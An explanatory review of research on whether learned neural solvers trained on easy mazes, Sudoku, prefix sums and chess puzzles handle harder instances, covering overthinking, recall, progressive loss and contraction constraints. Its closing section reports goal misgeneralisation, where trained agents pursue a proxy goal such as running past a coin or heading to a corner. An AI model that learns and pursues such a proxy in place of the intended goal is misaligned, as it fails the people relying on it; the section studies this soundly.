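# Do learned solvers generalise to problems harder than those they were trained on?

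## What makes one problem harder than another for a learned solver?

A learned solver is a neural network that produces solutions to one kind of problem, such as mazes, Sudoku grids or delivery routes, after training on examples with known solutions. A single problem, such as one maze or one grid, is called an instance. Researchers use these puzzles because they can make an instance harder at will and check every answer, which lets them test whether a network that has seen only easy instances can solve hard ones. Conventional programs already solve most of the puzzles in this field well. Solving hard instances after training only on easy ones is called easy-to-hard generalisation, though some papers call it logical or algorithmic extrapolation. Length generalisation is the special case in which harder instances have longer inputs or longer solutions.

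During training, a network guesses the solution to a problem, and a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the known solution. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next example. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks this way on 50,000 small mazes and their solutions, without any information about how to search a maze. Each maze was an image with black walls and coloured squares for the start and goal, and each solution was a mask of the same size marking the shortest path.

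The training distribution is the process that generates the training instances, with its range of sizes, structures and difficulties. For those mazes it was a small program that carves corridors at random through a 9×9 grid. A trained model can ordinarily be expected to do well only on new instances from the same process, and even on those it can fail. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained ordinary layered networks on Sudoku puzzles until they fitted the training set, but the networks had mostly memorised it, and the best of them solved 2.6% of unseen puzzles from the same collection. An instance that the training process would rarely or never produce is out of distribution, and the expectation of good results doesn't apply to it. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, released their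 puzzle collections because conventionally trained models often fail on harder versions of tasks they do well.

A hand-written algorithm can take as many steps as a problem needs. Breadth-first search marks the start of a maze, then every open square next to it, then every unmarked open square next to those, until it reaches the goal. Following the marks backwards gives the shortest path. The same procedure works on a maze of any size, but a larger maze takes more steps. A standard network cannot add steps in this way, because its stack of layers performs a fixed amount of computation on every input of a given size. Weight-tied networks can, because they apply one block of layers repeatedly. Each application is called an iteration, and the network can run for more iterations on a test instance than it did in training. Extra iterations are one form of test-time compute, the computation a solver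 spends on an instance after training. They allow a longer computation but do not guarantee that it will be the right one.

### The difficulty axes

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) describe the test distribution as shifting away from the training distribution along an "intuitively defined difficulty axis". A difficulty axis is any measurable property along which instances get harder. Researchers have used several, which do not measure the same thing.

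Input size is the most common measure of difficulty. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and each output bit records whether the number of ones so far is odd, so 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) notes that a longer string requires more operations in sequence. For mazes, it trains solvers on 9×9 grids and tests them on grids as large as 201×201.

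A problem's solution can require more steps even when the problem stays the same size. Two mazes on the same grid may have paths of ten squares and of a hundred. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time into a target arrangement, *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) found that difficulty tracks the number of moves, though the number of blocks may vary. A step count leaves out how complex each step is and how the steps depend on one another. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) traced human difficulty to both. Ten cells that a player can fill in any order are easier than ten that each depend on the one before. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures this dependence by giving each Sudoku cell a level. A simple program fills every cell that the given digits determine directly, then every cell that has become determined as a result, and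 so on, and a cell's level depends on the round in which it is filled. Some cells can't be filled by these rules and require search.

One measure of a Sudoku puzzle's difficulty is how often a search program has to backtrack while solving it. The program tries a digit and follows the consequences. If they break a rule, it backtracks to its last guess and tries another digit. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) used this measure when it introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles on which a fast solver named tdoku backtracks 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times on Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles.

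Difficulty also depends on constraint density, which is how tightly the rules and given information restrict the unknowns. In Sudoku, the number of given digits is a rough measure of this density, since each one rules out options in its row, column and box. A grid with 34 givens usually leaves fewer options open than one with 17. Difficulty need not rise or fall steadily with density, however. Random logic formulas are hardest near a critical density and easier with fewer or more constraints.

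Chess puzzles have no obvious feature to count as a measure of difficulty, so researchers use ratings based on human attempts. When a person with a known rating attempts a puzzle on the website Lichess, the site updates both the person's and the puzzle's ratings as if the two had played a game. The puzzle's rating settles after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on those above. These ratings reliably order puzzles by how often people fail them, but they don't show what a network would have to do differently on the harder ones.

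### Harder, larger and unfamiliar

Experiments can separate these axes. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, trained small weight-tied transformers on three of the tasks. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a sequence draw on other positions. The networks ran for at most 30 iterations in training and for 500 in testing. Only the prefix-sum problems got larger as they got harder, since a Sudoku grid always has 81 cells and a chessboard always has 64 squares. The table gives the average over ten training runs for the best configuration on each task.

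| Task | Training range | Harder range | Solved, training range | Solved, harder range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sudoku | up to 38 backtracks | more than 38 backtracks | 57.8% | 34.7% |
| Chess puzzles | rating below 1,600 | rating 1,600 to 2,000 | 78.3% | 41.3% |

Making prefix-sum problems sixteen times larger barely reduced the success rate, while harder instances of unchanged size reduced successes by 40% in Sudoku and by nearly half in chess. These results do not show that size is harmless in general. There is no common scale for comparing bits with rating points, and the prefix-sum result depended heavily on the solver's design. Another configuration in the same study solved 99.3% of the 32-bit strings but none of the 512-bit ones, a failure that could not be foreseen from its score on the training range.

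An instance can also be unfamiliar without being harder for a person or a conventional program. The usual maze generator places the start in a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues removed only this condition, which makes no difference to breadth-first search. A weight-tied network from 2022 that had solved all their standard test mazes, up to 99×99, fell from 100% to 72% on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on. A second network fell to 94%. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, and more iterations did not fix the failures, which suggests that the start position and the size test different things.

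Learned solvers can also fail on instances that look trivially easy. The network from the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* paper (HRM) is trained on very hard Sudoku puzzles and solves many of them. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave it completed grids from which they had erased a single row or a single cell. With one cell missing, it sometimes got the whole grid wrong. More often it found the answer within a few iterations and then overwrote it, and it remained stable on such puzzles only about 75% of the time. The correct answer was therefore not reliably a fixed point (a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged), let alone an attractor (a state or set of states towards which repeated application pulls nearby ones). The failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added partly solved copies of the training puzzles, so the cause was the lack of nearly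 finished grids in the training data, not the difficulty of the puzzles.

### Difficulty for whom?

A difficulty rating measures how hard a problem is for a particular solver, and ratings transfer poorly between solvers. Pelánek compared many candidate ratings with human solving times for more than 1,700 Sudoku puzzles, using times from hundreds of people on each. Ratings based on backtracking search predicted human times poorly, and some did worse than a count of the given digits. A model that imitates human deductions did much better. Its correlation with human times was 0.88, or 0.95 when combined with older Sudoku-specific ratings.

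*Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for a common scale. It proposes two measures, one based on translating the puzzle into a logic formula and the other on counting cycles of human strategies within a backtracking search. Both agree with the difficulty labels of four out of five websites. But Pelánek had already objected to this kind of test because computer programs assign the labels of nearly all published puzzles, so agreement with the labels mostly shows consistency between programs.

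Solver-based difficulty ratings only partly predict which puzzles a network can solve. A language model trained on Sudoku in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) solved nearly all puzzles for which a rating program needed few guesses, and around half of those for which the program needed between 3 and 3.5 on average. The rating was therefore related to the network's accuracy, although the paper calls it an imperfect measure. When Huang and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their own weight-tied model against the solver-based ratings of Sudoku-Extreme, the relationship did not hold for every puzzle. The model solved some of the highest-rated puzzles and failed on some with lower ratings.

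The most likely explanation is that a backtrack count measures how often one program, guessing in one order, has to undo a guess. An unlucky first guess can give a puzzle a high rating, but that is no reason to expect the puzzle to be harder for a network that revises the whole grid at every iteration. These ratings can sort thousands of puzzles into an easier and a harder group, but they are a weak basis for saying that a network should have solved one puzzle because it solved another. Some researchers now estimate difficulty from the answers of many language models instead of using classical solvers. This measure is more closely related to how networks perform, but it depends on which models are sampled.

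### How to read a reported accuracy

Most papers on learned solvers report exact accuracy, the share of instances whose whole solution is right. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024), for example, counts an answer as a failure if it has one wrong bit in a prefix sum or one wrong pixel in a maze. The alternative is to give credit for each correct cell, and the two scores can be far apart. A network that made exactly one mistake in every 81-cell Sudoku grid would get 98.8% of cells right but have an exact accuracy of zero.

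Real errors are less evenly spread than independent errors would be. The best small model in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* filled 91.13% of cells correctly and completed 71.69% of boards. If its errors were independent and each board had, say, 50 blank cells, only about 1% of boards would have been correct (0.9113 to the power of 50). All the wrong cells were in the 28.31% of boards that failed, so on average nearly a third of the cells in a failed board were wrong. We would expect this clustering in Sudoku because a wrong digit in one place forces wrong digits elsewhere.

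Exact accuracy also falls with length, even when a network is equally accurate on every bit. If it gets each bit wrong with an independent probability of 0.1%, it solves 97% of 32-bit strings but only 60% of 512-bit strings. A drop in exact accuracy on longer strings therefore does not by itself show that the method has become less accurate on each bit, and measuring per-bit accuracy helps to check whether it has.

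The scoring rule also has to fit the problem. A well-formed Sudoku has one solution, so comparing an answer with the stored one gives the same result as using a verifier, which checks a proposed solution without having to find one. Huang and colleagues note, however, that in a popular set of 30×30 mazes most instances have several shortest paths while the data list only one, so a network can be penalised for a correct route. They built a replacement set in which every maze has a single shortest path.

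A solver's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the network trained on, what the test contained and how the two differ. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) compared neural Sudoku solvers whose accuracies were measured on puzzles with 24 to 36 givens in one case, 27 to 37 in another and 17 to 34 in a third. Ranking those solvers by accuracy alone would partly reflect differences between the test sets.

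HRM solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles on which several leading language models of early 2025 scored zero. It had trained on 1,000 puzzles of the same difficulty as the test, together with altered copies of them, so its score doesn't show that it can generalise from easy problems to harder ones. Labovich argues that the published results for both HRM and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, come from tests within the training distribution, and so leave open whether either network can solve puzzles harder than those it trained on.

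## Can a network solve larger puzzles by computing for longer?

A weight-tied network can solve larger puzzles than those it trained on by running for more iterations. Only some training methods produce this ability, and the extra iterations sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Much of the evidence comes from a series of experiments that Schwarzschild and colleagues began in 2021. They trained networks on 32-bit prefix sums and on the 9×9 mazes and easier chess puzzles described above, then tested them on strings of up to 48 bits, 13×13 mazes and harder chess puzzles.

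In these networks, an input layer turns the puzzle into features, a list of numbers for each position (a bit, a pixel or a chessboard square). A block of four layers updates the features at every iteration, and three output layers turn the final features into an answer. Every layer is a convolution, which computes the new numbers at each position from the old numbers there and at its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The network can therefore process a maze of any size, but information moves only one position per layer, so it needs many layers to cross a large maze.

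For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks, which have the same layers but separate weights for each block. A weight-tied network run for 11 iterations and a feed-forward network with 11 blocks are both 48 layers deep (11 blocks of four, plus the input and output layers). At this depth, the weight-tied networks solved 35% of 40-bit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 23%. At 44 layers, the weight-tied networks scored 30% on 13×13 mazes and the feed-forward networks scored 23%.

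Extra iterations made a larger difference. Weight-tied networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% with five more iterations. On the longer strings, extra iterations raised accuracy above 90%. Deeper feed-forward networks did not show the same improvement. Those with 132 to 528 layers fitted the 32-bit training strings well but solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings. In chess, extra iterations helped only a little.

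### Overthinking

Running for longer can also destroy a correct answer. In one maze that Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate, the output is right for two iterations and then a few pixels flip. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues named this problem overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), and found that some networks collapse entirely when they run for too long. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) ran one kind of weight-tied network for 50 iterations on 512 unseen chess puzzles. It had the right move at some iteration for 85% of the puzzles, but for none of them at iteration 50.

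Bansal and colleagues found that using the output from the network's most confident iteration, as the 2021 experiments did, reduces overthinking only marginally.

Much of the problem comes from how these networks are trained. Standard training compares the answer with the solution after a fixed number of iterations, so it doesn't penalise weights that ruin the answer one iteration later. The original networks also receive the puzzle only at the start. After that, the features are the only record of the puzzle, and the network cannot restore that record if repeated updates distort it.

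### Recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues changed both the network and its training. Write x for the puzzle, p for the input layer, r for the repeated block, h for the output layers and m for the number of iterations. The original network computes

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

which means that p produces the features, r updates them m times, and h reads off the answer. Their change to the network, called recall, supplies the puzzle again at every iteration:

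f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x), x))

Each iteration now turns the features φ into r([φ, x]), where [φ, x] is the features stacked with the puzzle input x. An additional convolution brings the stack back to the features' usual size. If the features have lost some detail of the puzzle, the next iteration can restore it.

Their change to the training, the progressive loss, teaches the block to improve a partly worked state. If m is the largest number of iterations in training, each training step goes as follows:

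1. Choose a random whole number n from 0 to m − 1, and another, k, from 1 to m − n.
2. Run the block n times and keep the resulting features as a starting point. Discard the gradients, which record how the weights influenced those features.
3. Run the block k more times and compare the answer with the solution. This gives the progressive loss.
4. Run the network again from the beginning for all m iterations. This gives the ordinary loss.
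5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss.

Suppose that n is 12 and k is 9. The network then has nine iterations to finish a puzzle from the state reached after the first 12, and the adjustment does not account for how those 12 produced that state. Because the starting point keeps changing, the network cannot rely on a behaviour that occurs only at, say, the fifth iteration. The best value of α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes.

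In these experiments, the networks ran for at most 30 iterations during training. The loss does not directly require an answer to last for 1,000 iterations, so lasting that long is a kind of generalisation.

### How far the improved networks reach

Bansal and colleagues tested every combination of the two changes on much larger problems than they used in 2021, but kept the training problems the same size. The table shows average accuracy at the best iteration for each kind of network.

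| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Weight-tied, neither change | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for nearly all of the gain on long strings, where adding the progressive loss mainly made networks peak sooner, at iteration 237 instead of 466. On mazes, results with recall alone varied widely from run to run. Adding the progressive loss raised the average from 83% to 97% and made the results nearly the same across runs.

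In chess, either change alone brought most of the gain of about four points. The table makes the benefit of combining them hard to see because it shows only the best iteration. Networks with both changes stayed accurate as they ran longer, while the others became much less accurate after about 70 iterations.

The best networks also solved 74% of a set of 100 still larger mazes, each 201×201. Another 20 answers had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven, so exact accuracy understates how close the networks came. A maze of this size took about 2,000 iterations, or 10,000 layers. The paper also shows one 801×801 maze that a network solved after 20,000 iterations. All these test mazes differ from the training mazes mainly in size, and Knutson and colleagues found that the same networks fail when mazes change in other ways.

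These averages exclude every run that failed to reach 99% accuracy on its own training problems. This removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. Someone who trains a single network should therefore expect a lower chance of success on larger puzzles than the table suggests.

Success on moderately larger puzzles is also weak evidence of success on much larger ones. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with an alternative loss that penalised them for taking longer. These networks solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

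In chess, the networks with both changes solved 94% of unseen puzzles from the training range and 83% of the next harder group. The changes also helped on still harder puzzles, but accuracy eventually stopped improving with more iterations. A chessboard stays the same size, so the extra iterations are not needed to carry information across a larger input, as they are in a maze. It is unclear what the harder puzzles require instead.

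### Erased and swapped features

If each update uses the puzzle to correct the features, a network should be able to recover from damage to them. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes. They added random noise to the features after the first iteration, replaced the features with zeros, or ran the network on one maze for 50 iterations and then swapped in the features from a different maze.

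Networks with recall and the progressive loss solved essentially all the mazes in every case. After a swap, they took about 29 iterations on average to return to the right solution, compared with 22 for an undisturbed maze. Networks with recall alone did almost as well, solving 96% after the features were set to zero and 97% after a swap.

Networks without recall solved no mazes in any of these tests. This was inevitable when the features were erased or swapped, because those networks have no other record of the maze. The recovery of the networks with recall is more informative, because it shows that they can reach the solution from very different starting states and do not need the features the input layer produced.

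Changing the puzzle partway through gave similar results. When the researchers flipped one bit of a 48-bit string after 50 iterations, the network corrected its answer. It recovered faster from flips near the end of the string, which affect fewer output bits. When they moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start, the network solved the new maze within a few iterations.

They also measured how much the features change from one iteration to the next. With recall, the changes shrink, as they would if the features were approaching a fixed point. This happens even when the input is random noise instead of a maze. Without recall, the changes grow without limit.

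### Networks built to settle

Recall makes settling likely but does not guarantee it. Bear and colleagues examined narrow networks with recall, which keep 32 numbers per position, compared with 400 in the prefix-sum networks of 2022. The narrow networks often failed to train or to generalise. The layers in their repeated blocks could typically enlarge these numbers, so over many iterations they could grow too large for the computer to represent.

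Their solution is to make the block a contraction. For one puzzle x and any two sets of features φ and ψ, an update must bring the two closer together:

‖r(φ, x) − r(ψ, x)‖ ≤ K ‖φ − ψ‖, with K < 1

The bars denote distance, and K is called a Lipschitz constant. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating such an update leads to the same fixed point from any starting state. After t iterations, the distance to that point is at most Kᵗ times the initial distance.

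To keep K below one, Bear and colleagues divide the weights of each layer by their spectral norm, the largest factor by which those weights can stretch a vector. The factors of successive layers multiply, so if each is below one, their product is too. The puzzle's contribution doesn't have to be limited this way, because it is the same in both updates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

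Standard blocks also add their input to their output, which could push K above one. The constrained block replaces this sum with a weighted average of the input φ and the layers' output B(φ), given by (1 − γ)φ + γB(φ) with γ between 0 and 1.

A value of K just below one works better than a small one. With K at 0.9, less than 5% of the original distance can remain after 30 iterations, and the features may settle before information has crossed a large maze. With K at 0.99, up to 74% can remain. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is the right answer, which only training can make it.

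On 512-bit strings, 28 of 30 constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of 30 ordinary recall networks of the same width. The wide networks of 2022 had already averaged 97%, so on this task the constraint mainly makes small networks more reliable.

The maze results are less impressive. Bear and colleagues trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33 ones, because constrained networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on anything larger. Going from 17×17 to 33×33 is also a much smaller step than going from 9×9 to 59×59.

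The constraint did not remove the ceiling in chess either. Bear and colleagues point out that their networks never fully learned the training puzzles, so failures on harder ones are unsurprising. That cannot fully explain the ceiling, because the wider 2022 networks solved more than 99% of their training puzzles and reached a similar one.

They also trained constrained networks to find short round trips through 15 cities and tested them on 30. The trips had an average length of 6.0, much shorter than the 15.0 of random trips but longer than the 3.5 obtained by always going to the nearest unvisited city.

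### Attempts to reproduce and extend the results

The maze result has proved hard to reproduce in a smaller network. Tran and colleagues trained recall networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 31×31 mazes, which should be easier than 59×59. The networks solved 74% of the mazes on average without the progressive loss and 75% with it. One run without it solved nearly every maze, while another levelled off at 48%. Their repeated block had two convolutional layers instead of four, so this is not an exact replication, and the averages seem to rest on very few runs. Still, these results suggest that the 97% result depends on network details that the two remedies do not cover.

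Their chess results, by contrast, support the progressive loss. The network that lost every correct move by iteration 50 had recall but was trained with the ordinary loss. Its accuracy on the full test set fell from a peak of 81% to 1%. With the progressive loss, accuracy peaked at 83.5% and remained at that level at iteration 50.

Tran and colleagues also propose a training method called DART. It adds a little random noise to the target solutions and trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish the solver's answers from these noisy targets. The solver is trained to produce answers that are correct and that the critic scores highly. DART raised accuracy on 31×31 mazes to 99.9%. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that trains the solver to be less than fully confident in each pixel, reached 98% on the mazes but did not prevent the collapse in chess.

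It is still uncertain why the progressive loss works. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments never separated the effects of the random starting point and the discarded gradients. Bansal and colleagues set n to zero in every training step, which lowered accuracy on 512-bit strings from 97% to 90%, but this removes both the random starting point and the early gradients that would be discarded.

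Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, separated the two in a different setting. They trained weight-tied transformers to simulate small machines that move between states as they read a string of symbols. These networks received the input again at every iteration, as with recall, but still overthought. Networks trained to give the final answer after 32 iterations were always right at that point, but only 61% of their answers were right at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64.

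With an adapted progressive loss, only one of three networks learned the task, and its accuracy later fell to 27%. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same random stopping points but discarded no gradients, all three networks learned it and were still 98% accurate at iteration 64. So on this task, varying the stopping point helped and discarding gradients hurt. Three networks per method on one task are too few to show whether the same is true for mazes.

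Zhou and colleagues got even better results by checking the answer for one symbol chosen at random in each example, instead of always the last symbol. The network works out the answer for the fifth symbol at about the fifth iteration, so it has to preserve that answer to be right at iteration 32. Networks trained this way kept 99.8% of their final answers at iteration 64.

Zhou and colleagues also retested a maze network that the 2022 researchers had released, using 32 mazes of size 9×9. The network solved all of them at every iteration from 25 to 120, with no sign of overthinking. They then froze each pixel's features at the iteration when its answer became final, and the network solved none of the mazes. When they waited four more iterations before freezing each pixel, it solved all 32. A pixel's updates evidently still matter to other pixels after its own answer is right. Stopping work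 on each pixel as soon as it looked finished, to save computation, would therefore break the solution.

Extra iterations can also help transformers answer questions that require longer chains of facts. Naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, requires finding John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained weight-tied transformers on chains of up to 12 invented facts. A network trained with eight iterations could handle chains of up to 19 facts when it ran for longer. But its margin of confidence in the right answer eventually declined with more iterations, and recall, which supplies the input at every iteration, did not prevent this. Recall therefore seems to help less generally than the maze and prefix-sum results suggested.

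Weight-tied language models trained on ordinary text have benefited less from running for more iterations. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained the Ouro models with at most four iterations and tested them with up to eight. Their performance peaked at around four and then declined.

Whether extra iterations help may depend on how the features behave after training. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) show that an answer can't change if the remaining changes to the features add up to less than the distance to the nearest state with a different answer. To encourage this, they penalised the size of the last feature update during training.

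They trained networks with 16 iterations on Sudoku grids and tested them on grids with more blanks. They accepted any valid completion, because most of those grids have several. Accuracy was 19% at 16 iterations and rose to 34% with more iterations. Without the penalty, the features drifted instead of settling, and accuracy was 3%. But settling was not sufficient, since a version without the connections along rows, columns and boxes settled most strongly of all and solved no grids.

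Viakhirev and colleagues also tested longer solutions and larger inputs separately. In a task about finding which points can be reached in a graph (a set of points joined by links), their solvers handled longer paths when the number of points stayed the same. Solvers that did well on the graph sizes in their training failed on larger graphs, however long they ran. More iterations give a solver more steps, but the update it repeats must also work at the new size. The convolutional maze solvers have an advantage because they apply the same local rule at every position, whatever the maze's size.

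## Have these networks learned an algorithm?

The maze solvers apply one local rule at every position, but success on larger mazes does not show what that rule is. Knutson and colleagues say that a network has learned an algorithm if the algorithm is correct, people can interpret it and it scales to harder problems. They tested two published maze solvers against this standard and concluded that one only partly meets it. Its answers closely match those of a simple rule that works in mazes without loops, but it fails on some mazes that the simple rule would solve.

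### Retesting two maze solvers

The solver that comes closest is DT-Net, which is Knutson and colleagues' name for the network with recall and the progressive loss from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They compared it with PI-Net, from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). PI-Net is an equilibrium model, which uses a numerical method to search for a fixed point of its repeated block and reads the answer from there. Each network has about 780,000 weights, and both trained on the same 9×9 mazes.

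Those mazes all start in a dead end and contain no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. Knutson and colleagues generated new mazes whose size, start position and loops they could vary separately. To add loops, they opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells in a finished maze with probability p.

With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 standard mazes at each of ten sizes up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59×59. Its results were the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so too few iterations does not explain the decline.

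On 9×9 mazes whose start could have several open neighbours, DT-Net failed 28% of the time and PI-Net 6%. These rates understate how often the networks fail when the start does have several open neighbours, because some of the randomly chosen starts had only one. Both networks were less accurate the more neighbours the start had. Some answers were wrong by only a pixel or two, often at the start or next to it, while others lacked large parts of the path.

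Loops caused failures in both networks, and accuracy fell quickly as p rose. DT-Net's answers stopped changing after 30 iterations, so running it longer did not help. Knutson and colleagues accepted any valid path of minimal length, so the scoring did not cause the failures.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers on mazes with loops still contained the loops. A maze-solving method called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a research proposal on the Alignment Forum, describes the method as discarding, at every step, each square that has only one remaining neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal.

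In the two mazes below, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and the other letters are open squares. The mazes differ only at square F, which is a wall in the left maze and open in the right one.

```
Without a loop        With a loop

A B C H I             A B C H I
S # D # #             S # D # #
E # G # #             E F G # #
```

In the maze on the left, E and I each have one open neighbour, so the first round fills them. H now has only one open neighbour, C, so the second round fills it. Every remaining square between S and G has two open neighbours, so the filling stops and leaves the path S, A, B, C, D, G.

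In the maze on the right, the rule fills I and then H as before, but E now has two neighbours, S and F, so it stays open. The result is a ring containing both the shortest path, S, E, F, G, and the longer way round through A, B, C and D, and dead-end filling gives no way to choose between them.

The same reasoning applies to mazes of any size. In a maze without loops, every side branch has a dead end, and the rule can fill the branch from there back to the junction. The rule can't fill a loop that joins two routes to the goal, because the loop has no dead end to start from. The rule also suits a convolutional network, because updating a square requires information only about its neighbours, and longer branches just take more rounds.

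A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, had come across this behaviour in February 2023. In work later posted as *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the researcher trained a network of the same design on 9×9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. The plots suggested that the network marks dead ends and spreads the marks back along the corridors, continuing past a junction only once all but one of its branches have filled. The researcher learned only later that this was a known algorithm. The interpretation is based on one network and one maze, but it covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

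In a much larger comparison of final answers, Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. The two outputs were identical in 98.8% of cases. Agreement on loop-free mazes is weak evidence, because any correct solver would give the same answer. Mazes with loops are more informative, because there are many ways to get them wrong and DT-Net usually produced the same wrong answer as dead-end filling.

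PI-Net's answers rarely matched the output of dead-end filling exactly. They often looked like that output with pieces of the path missing, so PI-Net may have learned a less accurate version of the rule.

DT-Net often fails on mazes whose start has several open neighbours, which prevents Knutson and colleagues from saying that it simply learned dead-end filling. That rule works on the maze in the drawing, even though the start has two open neighbours, A and E. The 98.8% figure does not reflect this mismatch because the comparison used only mazes that start in a dead end. DT-Net may rely on the start having a single exit, as it always did in training, but Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes it solved and those it failed.

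Dead-end filling also requires only a very small model. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 parameters on 30×30 mazes that have only one path between the endpoints. The model starts with every open square marked as part of the path and updates each square based on the 3×3 area around it. After 0.13 seconds of training, it solved every test maze, and its learned weights amount to a procedure for pruning dead ends. Hoover and colleagues had to extend the model before it could solve a collection of mazes with several routes. A high score on loop-free mazes is therefore poor evidence that a network can find shortest paths in general.

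### Goal misgeneralisation

Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failures on loops are a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only on the training data. The usual examples come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by receiving rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained one such program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

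They also trained a program to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the program still went to the corner. The learned goal is not always this clear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a related network that was trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. This network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

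*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, including those that, like DT-Net, receive no rewards. To meet the definition, a system must behave badly in the new setting, keep the abilities that the intended task requires, and perform some other task nearly optimally. A "goal" here is just a task that the behaviour fits, and the network does not need to represent it internally or want anything.

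DT-Net's intended task is to find the shortest path, and the alternative is to remove everything that leads to a dead end. Both tasks have the same answer on every training maze. On mazes with loops, DT-Net still does the alternative task well, which fits the definition. Its failures when the start has several neighbours don't fit, because those answers don't solve any obvious task. They look more like an ordinary loss of ability.

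It is also unclear whether DT-Net is capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little further training would make it perform well. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, so their experiments don't show whether the original DT-Net could quickly learn to handle loops.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

More varied training data can reduce goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour. Knutson and colleagues tried the equivalent for mazes by training new networks with values of p from 0 to 0.99, while keeping the training mazes at 9×9.

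Overall test accuracy rose sharply when p increased from 0 to only 0.01, especially for the DT-Net design. A 9×9 maze has 16 internal walls that could open to make a loop, so at p = 0.01 about 15% of the training mazes contain at least one loop. Knutson and colleagues suggest that these examples may lead the network to learn a different algorithm that can handle loops.

But they could not identify that algorithm. The new networks' mistakes followed no consistent pattern, and their accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. They were also worse at solving mazes larger than those they had trained on, whereas DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes had solved larger ones perfectly. The added variety therefore fixed one kind of failure but made another worse.

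Part of the reason may be that mazes with loops are harder to solve. Finding the shortest path means comparing the lengths of routes that may separate and meet again far away, which pruning dead ends never requires. A 9×9 maze has room only for small loops, so it gives a network little practice at comparing long routes.

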